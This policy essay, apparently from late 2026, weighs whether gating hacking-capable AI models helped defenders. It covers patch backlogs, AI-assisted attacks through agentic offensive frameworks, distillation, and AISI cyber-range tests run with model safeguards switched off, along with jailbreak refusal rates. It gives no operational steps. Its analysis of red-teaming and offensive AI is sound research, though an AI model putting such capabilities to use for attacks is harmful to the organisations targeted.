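The bottleneck was the number of people available to deal with suspected flaws. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 of them, of which staff had reviewed about 6,000. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had already asked Anthropic to slow down. Paid colleagues would have helped them more than a few more months of restricted access.

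Companies that could assign staff to the work patched flaws much faster than open-source maintainers did. In three weeks in May, customers of Claude Security used Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November.

It is also unclear how much of the bug-finding depended on the restricted model. Epoch AI found that newly recorded serious flaws across 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But extra spending may explain much of that rise, since older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. By mid-May, outside tests suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at finding bugs and writing exploits, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human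 intervention* (2026). OpenAI restricted that model too, so it gave defenders a second option that the public did not have.

Other people were evidently finding the same flaws, since the ledger listed two duplicates in September and 1,670 in November. VulnCheck had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to find and fix it first. The software's users benefit if that person is a defender, but an attacker could rediscover the flaw just as easily, which makes the slow repairs more worrying.

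### The attacks of autumn 2026

For months, attacks did not rise in step with the number of newly discovered flaws. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. On November 3, Richard Horne, head of the UK's NCSC, said that the Linux kernel project had patched more than 1,000 flaws in a month. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

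Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both statements can be true if the attackers mostly used old weaknesses instead of the new flaws.

The NCSC's description supports that reading. Attackers were using what it calls agentic offensive frameworks, programs written for authorised break-in tests that let an AI model work through an attack on its own. The best known, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. These programs are fast, cheap to run and exhaustive. They can take minutes to find a forgotten key or an unprotected API that might once have gone unnoticed for years. They are also noisy, so they are easy to detect, at least for now. According to Martin, the NCSC said that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly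 everything it had seen.

#### Did the gate help?

Attacks began to rise just after GLM-5.3's weights came out, which critics of gating can cite against it. But the frameworks may matter more than any particular model, because breaking in with a forgotten key doesn't require the ability to write exploits. The rise might also have started earlier or been worse if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

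Supporters can answer that preparation works if good practice stops nearly all the attacks. But most of this good practice is much older than Mythos Preview, and an organisation that had ignored it for ten years had no special reason to adopt it during those five months. The finding could also count against the gate, since it suggests that Anthropic was restricting a skill that most attackers didn't need.

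The incident reports also leave out the cases that matter most. If a company repaired a flaw in May and nobody attacked it in October, there is no report. A careful intruder who used an unknown flaw may not be discovered for months. The same problem affects VulnCheck's finding that attackers have used only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated, but successful patching would produce the same result.

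OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April, and no catastrophe followed. This is reasonable evidence that a developer could sell a model somewhat below Mythos Preview's level behind a domain gate without immediate disaster. Some people argue that the launch is a better test because GPT-5.5's hacking scores were similar to Mythos Preview's, but some of the comparisons used the weaker early version of Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's safeguards blocked some requests.

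A more direct test would compare the first group of about 50 organisations, which Anthropic admitted in April, with the 150 it added in June. If early access helped, attackers should have had less success in the following months against the first group's software than against similar software from the second. The comparison would be difficult because Anthropic chose the most important organisations first and companies rarely publish full records of their breaches.

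### What the delay costs

The delay most clearly harms defenders who don't have access. On June 2, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It had given access to about 200 organisations, at most one for every thousand in that estimate. Verified individuals couldn't apply for a Mythos model until October, when anyone could already download GLM-5.3.

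Anthropic tried to choose partners whose repairs would protect other people. It estimated that a major attack on most of the June group could affect more than 100 million people. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, that would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake bank website. Everyone who installs the patch for that flaw benefits without using the model. But nobody else will repair software that only one hospital uses, and a hospital without security staff would need more than access to the model. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts made a similar point about the wider access in October.

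#### Power in a few hands

Restricting access lets the company that sells a model decide who can use it for defense first. CEPA, a Washington think tank, suspects that some of the alarm about Mythos came from a publicity campaign meant to support regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them. Anthropic does gain from controlling access, but the danger isn't imaginary, since AISI independently measured the model's hacking ability.

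CEPA also thinks the countries with the largest signals intelligence agencies have probably had similar abilities for years. It offers no proof, but if it is right, restricting access does little against those governments. Restrictions would still matter for criminals and smaller states, who can't afford thousands of skilled hackers. CEPA says Mythos makes finding and exploiting flaws cheaper.

The preparation argument only partly addresses this concentration of power, because each restriction is temporary but the developer can also restrict its next model. Approved organisations could then always have better tools than everyone else, even though every tool eventually reaches the public.

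#### A false sense of security

People might also take fewer precautions because they think restricted access protects them. Nothing suggests that this happened in 2026. The announcement of Mythos Preview alarmed companies and governments, and software makers issued patches at record rates.

The risk may be greater with domain gates, because their success rates sound reassuring. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the hacking requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-6 Astra is much better at hacking, so the 8.5% of requests it did not refuse could be more useful to an attacker than the 41% that the older model did not refuse.

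#### Rivals who learn to do without

Cutting off a model's outputs gives rivals a reason to find other training data. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, thinks Chinese laboratories distil mainly because they lack good data. American companies can buy examples written by programmers and consultants from firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor. China has no comparable industry, and a team Xu met there had tried local vendors and found their work poor. Xu expects that if distillation stopped, demand would soon create such an industry, because it needs little capital and no difficult technology. Restricting access to Mythos or Fable would then set the Chinese laboratories back only temporarily.

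Xu may be right, but the preparation argument requires only a temporary setback, provided it lasts long enough. Xu doesn't estimate how long the setback would last, but the poor quality of the existing vendors suggests that it would be more than a few weeks.

One part of Xu's argument has not held up. Xu noted that Anthropic had not caught any of the large technology companies, which have data from their other businesses, collecting Claude's answers. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of by far the largest such campaign. Either Alibaba's own data was not enough, or Claude's answers were cheap enough that it collected them anyway.

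Xu also suggests letting some distillation continue, arguing that a student model can't surpass its teacher. That claim is too strong, because a student can keep improving through reinforcement learning. But the underlying worry is reasonable. If a gate pushes rivals to build their own sources of data, they may match the next capability faster, and one longer delay would lead to several shorter ones.

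### How a lead can last while every capability spreads

A developer can stay ahead forever without keeping any particular ability to itself. Suppose that the best closed models improve by *g* points a month on some test and open-weight models follow *L* months behind. The lead in points is then

$$\text{lead} = gL$$

The lead of the best closed models over open ones equals their monthly gain, *g*, times the lag in months, *L*. This lead stays constant while *g* and *L* do, but *L* months after a closed model reaches a score, a model that matches it is available to everyone. On Epoch AI's hacking index, the best closed models recently gained about two points a month, so a lag of five months implies a lead of about ten points. The actual lead over GLM-5.3 in October was 11 points.

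AISI's hacking tests show the same pattern. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a weakly defended network, and by July the open-weight Kimi K3 had completed it once. Meanwhile, AISI had been building harder tests. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

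Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results that AISI published on December 1.

| Model | Runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and its chief executive said it had expected the test to last much longer. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. But the test favoured the attacker because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were active, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models extra access at the start.

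If the policy goal is to keep American companies ahead of Chinese ones, these results are encouraging. The best closed models went from attacking a weakly defended network to attacking a hardened one in less than eight months, while the best open-weight models were still catching up with the closed models of April. But this lead does little to protect a business whose network resembles The Last Ones. The business's safety depends on what cheap, unrestricted models can do, and those models are improving every month.

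Toner considers the reply that defenders can use the newest models to protect themselves against older ones. This works to some extent, but somebody still has to do the work in each organisation. A bank with a security team may manage it, but a small charity probably won't unless its software suppliers do it.

The Zero Energy results also suggest that the NCSC's reassurance about good practice may not hold for long. The network follows many of the recommended practices, and the NCSC reviewed its design, but both Astra models got in. If open-weight models keep to their recent lag, one of them could do the same in the first half of 2027. By then, precautions that would have stopped nearly all of this autumn's attacks may not be enough. The NCSC's response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on the same day as the test results, warns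 that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

If the lag stays constant, defenders get the same amount of time to prepare for each new capability, but these periods overlap, and defenders have more work to do in each one if progress speeds up. With a five-month lag, doubling *g* would double the new hacking ability they had to prepare for in that time. Toner admits that adaptation might fail under such conditions.

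Anthropic is already planning for less time. From January 2027, it will apply a 30-day disclosure period, instead of the usual 90 days, to high- and critical-severity flaws, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Thirty days is still twice the average time maintainers took to patch a serious flaw in the spring, but most of the flaws reported to them by this November had no patch.
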